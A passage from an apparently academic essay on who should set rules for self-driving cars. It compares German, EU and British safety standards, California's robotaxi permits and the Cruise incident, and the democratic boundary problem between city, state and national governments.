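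Under the rules for ordinary driving, the state should license the cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, and manufacturers should program them to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. The rules also put human life before animals and property when an accident is unavoidable.

The ninth rule prohibits software from distinguishing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The software also must not "offset" victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who do not.

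The commission reconciles the ban on offsetting with the permission to reduce injuries by considering when the choice is made. The two rules seem to conflict because a car that hits one person instead of two seems to do both. The commission starts from a 2006 judgment of the Constitutional Court on a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. The victims in the airliner case are known when the decision is made, whereas engineers writing driving software cannot know whom a car will hit years later. The commission reasons that if the software lowers everyone's risk equally, it was in the interest even of the person it eventually kills. It compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

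This argument applies only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure", which is a demanding condition. The five-foot rule for overtaking cyclists would not meet this condition if some passengers, such as Marta, never cycled. If lawmakers applied it to everyday trade-offs, they would have to give up many rules that reduce injuries overall.

Even with that condition, the commission refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It was less sure about cases in which several people are already in danger and the only choice left is how many will die. Saving as many as possible seemed reasonable in those cases, but the members could not agree and called for further study.

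They also held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice his own life for others, so a passenger's safety does not automatically rank below that of an innocent person outside. But the car must not sacrifice someone who had no part in creating the risk to save its passenger. The report does not define who counts as uninvolved. A child on the pavement clearly does, but a cyclist is a harder case because he has chosen to use the road yet adds little danger to it.

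The commission also worried about agency. It describes a driver on a hillside road who could steer over the edge to avoid hitting children. In an automated car, a programmer has already made that choice, so even if the choice is correct, the driver did not make it. The commission saw a danger of paternalism if the state prescribed the right answer. It also denied that greater safety alone could justify making everyone use automated cars, so it would have let Viktor keep driving. It concluded that decisions about safety and freedom need a process of weighing "based on democracy and fundamental rights", but its own meetings were not such a process.

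### What became German law

On August 23, 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the ethical rules for automated driving, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The plan still placed no legal duty on manufacturers. In 2021 the government proposed amending the Road Traffic Act, in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The bill needed approval from the Bundestag, the directly elected house of parliament, and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. *Mit Auto-Autos gegen die Klimakrise?* (Kirchmair, 2021) dates the resulting law to July 27, 2021.

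The bill allows driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas. The vehicles must obey traffic law without human help and have an accident-avoidance system. The bill sets out a few principles for that system, which cover only part of what the commission recommended.

| Commission's rule on unavoidable accidents | In the bill's principles for accident avoidance? |
|---|---|
| Human life comes before property and animals | Yes, human life has the highest priority |
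| No choosing by age, sex or constitution | Yes, no weighting by personal characteristics |
| Reducing the number of injuries may be justifiable | Partly, as a general aim of avoiding and reducing harm |
| No offsetting of victims | No |
| No sacrifice of people who did not create the risk | No |

The official reasons for the provision cite the commission and the constitution's protection of human dignity, life and physical integrity. According to them, no legislature could list every possible dilemma, so a general rule gives programmers a better framework. This is a good reason not to regulate case by case, but it does not explain why the provision omits the last two rules in the table, which are both general. Perhaps the drafters thought the constitution already covered them, or that no engineer could program a car to recognise an uninvolved person, but the official reasons mention neither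 possibility.

The government also had economic motives. It listed no alternatives in the bill's "alternatives" section and warned there that further delay would endanger Germany's leading position in the technology. It sent the bill to the Bundesrat in February 2021 as particularly urgent.

Much of the detail is outside the statute. The transport ministry, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, issued technical rules in its *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). To get a permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, a manufacturer must make a binding declaration that its vehicle meets the statutory requirements. For a transitional period, the declaration is enough for any requirements the authority can't yet check. A ban on weighing people's lives by age is hard to check from outside, so the authority might for a time have to rely on the manufacturer's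 declaration that its vehicle complies.

The manufacturer must also put the declaration in the operating manual. According to the bill's official reasons, this will help win social acceptance by giving users proof of safety they can trust. That may well increase perceived legitimacy among owners, but cyclists and other people outside the car won't read its manual.

A company that loses its permit can challenge the decision, but cannot operate the vehicles under that permit while the challenge is pending. A cyclist who thinks the law protects him too little has slower options. He can vote, campaign, or complain to the Constitutional Court, as individuals successfully did over the hijacked-airliner law. The government also planned to evaluate the new provisions after the end of 2023, which gave critics a deadline for collecting evidence.

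### The European Union's approval rules

The EU also sought ethical advice from 14 experts, who wrote *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) for the European Commission. The report makes recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Fossa took their three dimensions of autonomy from it. The cover labels it an independent expert report, so it is advice to the Commission and not the Commission's policy.

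The binding rules came two years later and concern type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles that work in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two points or park themselves. Its preamble explains the legal basis and the need for safety evidence, but does not mention the ethics report.

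The mandate for these rules is indirect. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, in which national governments sit, passed a general vehicle-safety regulation in 2019. That regulation gave the Commission power to write detailed rules for automated vehicles, and a technical committee of national officials gave its opinion on them. A democratic account of authority allows this kind of delegation, but a voter who dislikes the rules will find it hard to know who is responsible for them.

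Under the regulation, a driving system must be free of "unreasonable risk" to the people in the vehicle and other road users. Risk is unreasonable if its overall level is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer must supply documents showing that its system meets this standard, run a safety management system, and report data once the vehicles are in use. Annex II adds performance requirements for ordinary traffic, emergencies and technical failures.

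The word "overall" could mean the total risk to everyone or the risk to each group. Suppose, with invented figures, that human-driven minibuses on a set of routes injure 20 cyclists and 10 passengers a year, and that driverless ones would injure 24 cyclists and 2 passengers. Total injuries would fall from 30 to 26, so the driverless minibuses would pass a test of total risk but fail one that doesn't allow the risk to rise for either group. The definition seems to fit total risk better. If so, this test alone would let a company make passengers safer by increasing the risk to cyclists.

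The European Transport Safety Council made a related objection, that the draft took too little account of pedestrians and cyclists and that its provisions for testing the vehicles did not systematically include wheelchair users or people on e-scooters. Approval of a minibus gives wheelchair users little assurance if nobody has tested how it reacts to a wheelchair.

Until March 2026, manufacturers in the EU could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year, under a special scheme for small series. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) extended the rules that month, preparing the way for unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves and adding safety requirements for them. While parking, such a car may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour (about 19 miles per hour), and when driving forward it must avoid all collisions with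 people or obstacles in its path. It can meet this requirement because it is moving slowly enough to stop, so the rules do not let it trade a cyclist's safety against its passenger's in a car park.

The manufacturer still makes some important choices, including the car's safety distance and its "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers then place an object of that size behind bends and on ramps to see if the car stops. The definition sets no minimum size, so a company whose system misses a crawling toddler might specify a taller child. To catch this, the approval authority would have to use its powers to decide what counts as passing and to demand extra tests.

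A national government that thinks the EU rules are too weak can still regulate how self-driving vehicles operate on its roads. An individual has fewer options, because EU courts rarely let private citizens challenge a general regulation directly. Groups such as the European Transport Safety Council can comment on draft rules, which helps their members.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

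A British law of 2018 let the transport secretary decide at his own discretion which vehicles to list as automated (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026), but he never listed any. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 limits that discretion. It became law on May 20, 2024 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*), and requires the minister to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles.

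Parliament decided that the statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The minister must have particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must report every year on how the vehicles perform.

The Department for Transport published a draft in its June 2026 consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*. The draft sets the standard at exactly the level of a careful and competent driver, the lowest the Act permits. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, that the chosen one matches a planned United Nations regulation, and that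 a stricter one would delay cars that could save lives.

The argument about delay depends on figures the department does not give. Suppose average drivers cause 100 injuries a year, careful drivers would cause 60, and cars built to a stricter standard would cause 40. If a standard based on careful drivers lets driverless cars replace all human drivers today, it prevents 400 injuries over ten years. The stricter standard prevents 60 a year once the cars arrive, so it prevents more injuries over those ten years if it delays the cars by less than three years and four months. A gradual rollout would change the numbers, but the choice would still depend on the length of the delay.

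The draft also sets no numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department points out that it would not have enough data when it had to decide. For example, if careful drivers seriously injure one cyclist every 20 million miles, a new fleet would have to cover about 60 million miles without seriously injuring any before its record alone could show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more dangerous. The department proposes to judge how the vehicles behave instead, much as a driving examiner does.

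Its ten principles include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. Two protect people like the cyclists on the minibus routes. Under one, the vehicles should improve safety "for all" and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under the other, they should interact safely with vulnerable people, including cyclists. An increase from 20 injured cyclists to 24 would count against the minibuses, even though the total number of people injured fell. But the draft does not define "disproportionate", so the company could argue that four more injured cyclists are in proportion to eight fewer injured passengers.

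Britain seems to give the public more chances to comment before the decision than the other two procedures do. The government asked for evidence in 2025 and held workshops, whose participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard but found it somewhat ambiguous. Anyone could respond to the 2026 draft until September 9, with no technical expertise required. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents had favoured the standard and 39% had opposed it. Respondents were self-selected, so these figures don't make the standard legitimate, but the department at least had to read and answer the objections.

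Parliament's main contribution was to pass the Act, which prevents the minister from adopting a standard below the one it contains. Members can also question the minister, who announced the consultation in a written statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026). He also told the Transport Committee by letter that the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027 (Transport Committee, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport*, 2026). The principles published in June 2026 are proposals, so the wording on "disproportionate" risk could still change.

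### One cyclist, three sets of rules

Suppose Marta's driverless car is overtaking a cyclist when he swerves towards it to avoid a pothole. If the car brakes and continues straight, it has a 10% chance of killing him, and Marta is in no danger. If it brakes and steers away from him, he is in no danger, but the car may hit an oncoming truck, and Marta has a 4% chance of being killed.

Ordinary traffic law has already settled part of the problem. Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers overtaking cyclists to leave at least 1.5 metres (just under five feet) in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. A driverless car has to obey the same rule, so Marta's three feet would be illegal in Germany. If the road is too narrow, the car must wait behind the cyclist. In Britain, Rule 163 of the Highway Code only advises human drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres at up to 30 miles per hour, but under the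 first of the draft principles, the minister would consider whether a self-driving car follows the Code before authorising it.

The swerve itself is harder.

| | What the rules forbid | What they require | What they leave to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (statute) | Weighing Marta and the cyclist by age, sex or health | A system designed to avoid and reduce harm | How to compare her 4% risk with his 10% |
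| European Union | A system with a higher overall risk than manual driving | Meeting the emergency requirements in Annex II, with evidence | The design of the safety concept and much of the evidence for it |
| Britain (draft) | Cars less safe than a careful and competent driver | Minimising potential harm, with consideration for cyclists | How to turn "careful" and "disproportionate" into code |

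The German aim of reducing harm favours steering away, because a 4% chance of killing the passenger is better than a 10% chance of killing someone outside the car. But if the manufacturer counts a passenger's life as worth three other lives, steering scores 0.12 and braking in line scores 0.10, so the car stays on its line. It is doubtful whether the statute forbids this weighting. The official reasons give age, sex and physical constitution as examples of personal characteristics, and being a passenger is not much like any of these. The 2021 provision is narrower than Mercedes-Benz's earlier claim that German law forbids favouring one person over another, although Germany's constitution may still support that claim.

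The commission's missing rules would not settle the case either, because the commission wrote them for choices between lives and the car has to choose between risks. If the cyclist counts as uninvolved, the car must not sacrifice him, but braking hard while he swerves towards it is not obviously a sacrifice. Steering away exposes Marta to a small risk of death, which is very different from shooting down an airliner full of people.

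The EU's test of overall risk compares a whole service with human drivers, so it can't be applied to a single swerve. Valuing passengers three times as highly as other people would matter only if it pushed the total risk too high. The emergency requirements apply separately. In Britain, an assessor would ask how a careful and competent person would behave. This helps in judging passing distances, but a human driver who swerves acts on reflex, with no considered policy that software could copy. The draft gives the manufacturer only general guidance on what the software's own policy should be.

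### The objection to expert commissions

Nobody elected Udo Di Fabio or the Daimler board member to decide how cars should treat cyclists. Estlund's question to experts, "what makes you boss?", applies to them, however much they knew about law and engineering. Christiano's point about bias also applies, because two carmakers and a motoring club had people on the commission and cyclists' organisations had none. Even if all the members acted in good faith, they may have found it easier to imagine a driver's dilemma than a cyclist's.

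The usual reply is that a commission needs no mandate to give advice, because the elected legislature can accept or refuse it. This answers the objection for the rules that the German parliament enacted. The ban on weighing people by personal characteristics now binds manufacturers because parliament passed a law, and it would bind them even if the commission had been badly chosen. Parliament also had other advice. One expert's written statement to a Bundestag committee assessed how well the bill dealt with the technology's risks, including its ethical aspects.

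A defender of the commission can add that one of its rules, the ban on sacrificing innocent people, did not depend on the commission's own authority. The ban followed a ruling of the Constitutional Court, and the commission told lawmakers to observe it. The commission was reporting what it took to be a legal limit on everyone, including parliament.

The reply is weaker when applied to the advice that parliament did not enact. Legislators may leave a rule out of a statute because they rejected it, thought other law covered it, or never discussed it. Only a deliberate rejection amounts to a decision that manufacturers may do as they like. The bill's reasons for the provision don't mention the missing rules on offsetting and uninvolved people, so a cyclist can't tell which of these happened. The EU's procedure is even less clear, because the preamble to its approval rules doesn't discuss the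 2020 report.

A commission can also influence a legislature that is free to ignore it, because it chooses which problems to analyse and offers wording that a busy ministry can copy. The German report devotes pages to cars that must choose whom to kill, but only one sentence, in its fifth rule, to driving in a way that poses little risk to vulnerable road users. The bill likewise contains principles for unavoidable accidents but none for dividing small risks between passengers and cyclists in normal traffic. If the commission had included someone from a cyclists' organisation, legislators might have had a proposal on passing distances or speed to consider.

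Britain's experts were more reluctant to choose. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the rules for automated vehicles. *Automated vehicles* describes how they consulted on three possible safety standards. Everyone agreed that the cars should be safer overall than human drivers, but they disagreed about the rest. The Law Commissions therefore recommended a law requiring the minister to publish a standard. They set out the options but left the choice to someone whom Parliament could question and voters could help to remove.

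Governments that ask a commission for recommendations could copy part of this by replying publicly to each one, with a reason for adopting or rejecting it, before the legislature votes. A German reply on uninvolved people might have needed only a paragraph. Manufacturers would have learned from it whether the omission was deliberate, and cyclists would have had a definite position to oppose.

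## Should the city, the state or the nation decide?

British voters can help to remove a minister who picks a bad safety standard, which gives the standard some authority if those voters are the right people to decide. San Francisco's elected supervisors, California's legislature and Congress could each claim a democratic mandate to regulate robotaxis, and their electorates might want different things. Political philosophers call the choice between such electorates the boundary problem. A vote can't settle it, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote.

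### Three people on the same street

Suppose San Francisco had the power to decide how cautiously driverless cars must behave around pedestrians and cyclists. Nora lives in the city, works from home and crosses two streets a day. Sam commutes from Oakland 230 days a year and crosses 12 streets each time. Elena lives in Daly City, the next town, and cycles through San Francisco on Sundays.

One answer to the boundary problem is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects. Sam then has a better claim than Nora, because he crosses 2,760 streets a year and she crosses 730. Elena has a claim too. According to *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, some supporters of this principle want everyone affected to have equal influence, while others want influence to be proportional to people's stakes. If people's stakes were proportional to their street crossings, proportional influence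 would give Sam nearly four votes to Nora's one.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin found that the simplest version of the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and what they decide depends on who votes. He avoids this by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he accepts that this leads, in an ideal world, to one global electorate that votes on everything. He sees no harm in including people with no stake, since they would vote at random and make no difference to the outcome.

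That is true only on average. Suppose 1,000 people use a street and favour cautious cars by 520 to 480, while a million people with no stake vote by tossing coins. The coin-tossers would typically give one side a lead of several hundred votes, far more than the users' majority of 40. The street's users would therefore get their way only about 52% of the time. If the others stayed at home, they would gain nothing from having the vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, and that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries.

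Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, doubts that having a stake in a decision is enough to entitle someone to vote on it. A job applicant has a great deal at stake and is entitled to fair consideration, but nobody thinks she should sit on the selection committee. By the same reasoning, San Francisco might owe Sam a hearing but not a vote.

The rival answer is that everyone subject to the decision should get a vote. People who live under binding rules risk domination by whoever makes them, and a vote gives them some protection. Applied to a single rule about driving software, this principle would, strangely, give a say to Waymo but not to the people in the crosswalk, because the rule binds the company that runs the software and doesn't require Nora, Sam or Elena to do anything.

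A supporter can reply that the principle, as Miller understands it, concerns subjection to a whole body of law that shapes a person's life. Nora clearly qualifies. Sam spends his working days under the city's laws, and Elena spends a few hours a week under them. Goodin discusses tourists, who must obey the road rules of countries where they cannot vote, and suggests that the vote belongs to people who intend to stay for the long term. That would exclude Elena, but it is less clear whether it would exclude Sam, who may have walked the same streets for 20 years.

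| | Exposure to the cars | Subject to city law | Votes in city elections | Votes in state elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 730 crossings a year | All the time | Yes | Yes |
| Sam | 2,760 crossings a year | Working days | No | Yes |
| Elena | Sunday rides | A few hours a week | No | Yes |

A state election includes all three, but San Franciscans make up only about 2% of California's population, so people who never encounter a robotaxi could easily outvote them. In New York even the state is too small, because many people who work in Manhattan live in New Jersey.

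Miller thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on who votes, when the area a decision covers and the range of issues a body may decide can also change. Oxford's city council decides about rubbish collection but not health services, and few people find that undemocratic. The philosopher Ben Saunders goes further in *Defining the demos* (2012), which argues for limiting what a group may do instead of giving a vote to everyone it affects. On that view, Elena doesn't need a vote in San Francisco if state law forbids the city from letting cars endanger cyclists. State legislators would still have to define "endanger", but Elena can vote for them.

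### Two permits and no veto

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may drive on public roads without a human at the wheel. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates electricity and ride-hailing companies, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The governor appoints the DMV's director and the CPUC's five commissioners.

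San Francisco has no veto because state law keeps traffic rules uniform throughout California. A city may not make its own rules on matters the state's Vehicle Code covers unless the legislature authorises it. Cities license taxis, but the CPUC regulates robotaxis as charter carriers, a category that includes limousines. Like anyone else, the city can file a protest with the CPUC.

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) considered whether Waymo and Cruise could run paid driverless services throughout San Francisco at all hours. Both companies could already carry passengers around the clock for free, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), so the main change was that they could charge fares, which make it worthwhile to run many more cars.

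The companies relied on their crash records. Waymo had reported no injuries in its first million miles without a human at the wheel. Cruise said that in its first million driverless miles, its cars had fewer than half as many collisions as human drivers in comparable conditions.

San Francisco's evidence was a count, as of August 7, of more than 50 occasions on which driverless cars had driven over fire hoses, entered emergency scenes or otherwise obstructed first responders. Police and fire representatives told the commission that the cars were "not ready for prime time" (Mission Local, 2023).

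These two bodies of evidence measure different things, so they don't conflict. A car that stops in front of a fire engine can delay it without causing a collision. If one delay in 50 leads to a death, a fleet could halve the number of collisions and still make the city more dangerous. Nobody could calculate the true rate of delays, because the state had not required the companies to report them.

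*California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* (Ionescu, 2023) describes six and a half hours of public comment, after which the commissioners approved both permits by three votes to one. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) explains that Waymo had met the existing requirements and submitted a complete application with a reasonable passenger safety plan. The dissenter, Genevieve Shiroma, wanted to wait three months while the companies explained how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been Cruise's lawyer until 2021 and did not recuse himself.

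The city asked the CPUC to suspend both decisions, but its leaders were divided. Mayor London Breed welcomed the result, according to *Driverless taxis get the green light in San Francisco* (Carey, 2023). A local veto would therefore have raised the question of whether the mayor, the supervisors or the fire chief should hold it.

A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed. The city had described this kind of risk, which the companies' figures had not covered, though one crash doesn't prove that the commission was wrong.

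### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, its usual response, and dragged the woman about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible because it clears the lane for other traffic.

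Cruise's staff met state and federal officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it a video ending when the car first stopped, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the full video on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The staff had chosen to rely on the video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. The firm criticised Cruise's leaders for poor judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the leaders had intended to deceive regulators.

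On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company's cars were not safe for public operation and that it had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended Cruise's permit the same day, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service nationwide. The CPUC fined the company $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the company's robotaxis the following month.

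The DMV had the same legal mandate throughout those three weeks, but it lacked the knowledge that would make its judgment better than anyone else's, which Raz's account of authority requires. While Cruise controlled the information, it also had some control over the decision. The public had even less information than the DMV, so it was no better placed to contest the permit.

Larger fines would help less than a second source of information. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company that honestly reports a crash is certain to lose its permit, which would cost it $50 million. If it hides the crash and gets caught, it loses the permit and pays a fine. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, hiding the crash is cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $450 million. If a second source raises that chance to nine in ten, a fine of $5.6 million is enough.

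San Francisco could have been part of that second source, because its police and firefighters attend serious crashes. The city had no vote on Cruise's permit, but a state regulator that took the city's reports seriously would have depended less on the company. The regulator could also require raw video and vehicle data within a day of any injury, instead of relying on a presentation.

### Cities ask for more power

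San Francisco has since had new reasons to complain about Waymo's cars. During a power cut in December 2025, traffic signals went dark across about a third of the city and driverless cars stopped in junctions. On July 4, 2026, several stalled among the crowds leaving the fireworks, and tow trucks took three to four hours to reach some of them. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that Breed's successor, Daniel Lurie, who had spoken in favour of the technology, then wrote to the state's transportation secretary. He could not impose requirements on the companies himself, so he asked the state to make them share live data with the city and prove in tests that their cars could cope with large events.

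Similarly, the CPUC approved Waymo's service in San Diego over a formal protest from the local transit agency. In September 2026, the month the service opened, the city council passed a resolution calling on the state to give cities more control, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). Waymo called the resolution premature and said it had already trained nearly 300 of the city's first responders.

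Governor Gavin Newsom signed a partial response, Senate Bill 1246, on September 30. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the law requires companies to notify local governments when their systems fail on a large scale and to provide technicians who can deal with incidents on site. It also creates local penalties for blocking emergency operations. Most of the law takes effect in July 2028, almost five years after San Francisco brought its list of incidents to the CPUC. It gives cities information and some means of redress, but no power to refuse the cars.

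Two Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would keep driverless cars out until the city had studied their effects, and would then require a human safety operator in each one. An advisory committee would recommend whether to admit the cars, with seats guaranteed for four labour organisations, including the App Drivers Union and the Teamsters, according to Reason (2025). Claims Journal (2025) reported that the councillor in charge of reviewing the proposal said that October that it needed more work before a vote.

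Drivers who may lose their livelihoods deserve a hearing. But Miller's objection to the affected-interests principle applies to this committee. He points out that when firms bid for a government contract, their employees may have a lot at stake, but nobody thinks those employees should help award it. Drivers' unions that advise on whether to admit a competitor are in much the same position, and so was a former Cruise lawyer who voted on Cruise's permit.

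The state of Massachusetts also backed away from driverless cars. After meeting labour leaders, the governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services, according to a Boston Globe report relayed by Wilkins (2026) in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*.

California's regulators overruled a reluctant city, but New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting cities such as Buffalo and Albany opt in to driverless pilots, with a $1 million fee for each participating company. She withdrew the plan in February 2026, before legislators could vote on it, which left cities that might have wanted the cars without that choice. Streetsblog's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* attributes the reversal to unions, safety advocates and an Uber-backed drivers' group, and reports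 that Waymo has since funded a coalition to argue for self-driving cars. In New York City, the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions have kept Waymo's driverless service out (Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*).

### Rules from Washington and Geneva

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated how manufacturers build cars, while states have licensed drivers and written traffic law. Driverless cars blur that division because the manufacturer also builds the system that does the driving.

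The SELF DRIVE Act would give the federal government most of the power. It would require federal safety standards for driverless vehicles by September 2027 and override state laws that restrict those vehicles. In February 2026 it advanced in the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 votes to 11, with support from Tesla and Honda, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. A truckers' association objects that the bill would let companies put driverless trucks on public roads without independent safety checks (FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* (2026)).

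The draft bill would also create a national crash database. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) explains that state and local agencies could use it but could not require companies to report the same crashes to them separately. This would spare companies some duplicate paperwork, but it would also remove a safeguard that mattered in the Cruise case, when the DMV learned of the dragging because another agency had dealt with the company separately.

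A second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would set federal rules for driverless commercial vehicles such as trucks. It passed a different House committee by 62 votes to 2 in May but never reached the full House. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) reports that Congress was expected to extend existing highway law and leave the negotiations to the new Congress that convenes on January 3, 2027. The states were therefore still largely in charge as 2026 was ending.

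Governments have gone further at the United Nations, whose World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must run a safety management system and present a "safety case", a documented argument that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. It must support that argument with simulations, track tests and road tests, and monitor the vehicles once they are in use.

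The forum adopted the rules in two forms because its members approve vehicles differently. One is a regulation for countries that recognise one another's approvals, including Britain, Japan and the members of the EU. The other is a global technical regulation under a treaty that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A country that votes for a global technical regulation must begin its own process for adopting it, but may decide not to adopt it.

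UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the rules as a way to keep countries from regulating the cars differently. They do little to settle the dispute in San Francisco, because a company can show that its cars pose no unreasonable risk overall without anyone deciding how many should be near the waterfront on July 4. The people the rules protect also have little direct control over them. Elena helps elect a president, whose officials send a delegation to Geneva, but a cyclist who dislikes the rules will struggle to find an official to vote out.

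### Who should decide what

The need for expertise is a good argument for uniform rules. California has more than 480 cities, and few of them could afford engineers to check a manufacturer's safety case. If each city ran its own tests, companies would repeat the same work hundreds of times, and the smallest cities would probably run the worst tests.

Another reason is that people travel between cities. Joan, the blind woman who wanted to visit her sister without asking for a lift, may have to cross a city boundary to get there. If her sister's city requires a human operator in every car and Joan's does not, a driverless car would have to leave her at the boundary.

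A local majority can also take mobility away from a few people while losing little itself. In October 2026 the Minneapolis city council voted to require a human monitor in every driverless taxi. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance as a "back-door ban" and stressed what the cars could do for disabled residents. The council failed to override his veto (CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). At a hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's disability access coordinator, Rachel Tanenhaus, called the cars "a key to independence" for many people whose disabilities affect their driving. Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026) adds that some rideshare drivers discriminate against disabled passengers.

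One argument for local power is that cities can learn of risks before the state does. San Francisco's firefighters knew about the hoses before the state had any system for counting such incidents. Risk is also concentrated in particular places. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 10 injuries a year in each of nine cities but cause 15 more in a tenth, which has steep streets and thick fog. A state that considered only the total would approve the cars everywhere and prevent 75 injuries a year. If it listened to the tenth city and kept the cars out of there, it would prevent 90, so local knowledge can improve the state's decision even when the state's only aim is to reduce total injuries.

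Cities are also easier to hold to account for their streets. A mayor who ignores blocked fire engines may lose the next election over it, but few Californians will choose a governor based on his appointments to the CPUC.

Most of these arguments are compatible if each level of government decides different things, as Miller's approach suggests. A national or international body can set the tests that every vehicle must pass, where expertise matters most and local conditions matter least. A state can issue permits and guarantee that people can travel between its cities. A city can decide where the cars pick people up, which streets they must avoid during a parade, and what they must do when a fire engine approaches. Frey accepted such a role for Minneapolis. In his veto letter, quoted in FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026), he complained that the ordinance ignored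 kerb management, emergency response and traffic enforcement.

A city could still use such powers to effectively ban self-driving cars, for example by closing every useful street to them. The state could require the city to give a safety reason for each restriction and let companies and disabled residents appeal. FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026) describes a proposal in Washington, DC, that would cap the number of driverless cars at 800 and require services to be accessible to disabled people.

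Some choices don't belong to a single level of government. How long a car waits for a pedestrian is part of its general driving ability, which suits a uniform rule, but a safe wait on an empty suburban road may be too short outside a school or a busy station. The state could set a minimum and let cities require longer waits at places they name. Sam would still have no vote on which crosswalks San Francisco chose, although he uses them more than Nora does. The state could at least require the city to notify commuters and answer their objections before it chose them.

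## What do the people affected regard as legitimate?

Suppose San Francisco answers Sam's objection to a crosswalk rule but keeps the rule. He might accept the decision, or he might feel that the city never meant to listen. These reactions differ in how legitimate he thinks the decision is. Surveys can measure this, but most surveys about self-driving cars ask whether people would ride in or buy one, or whether they approve of a particular rule.

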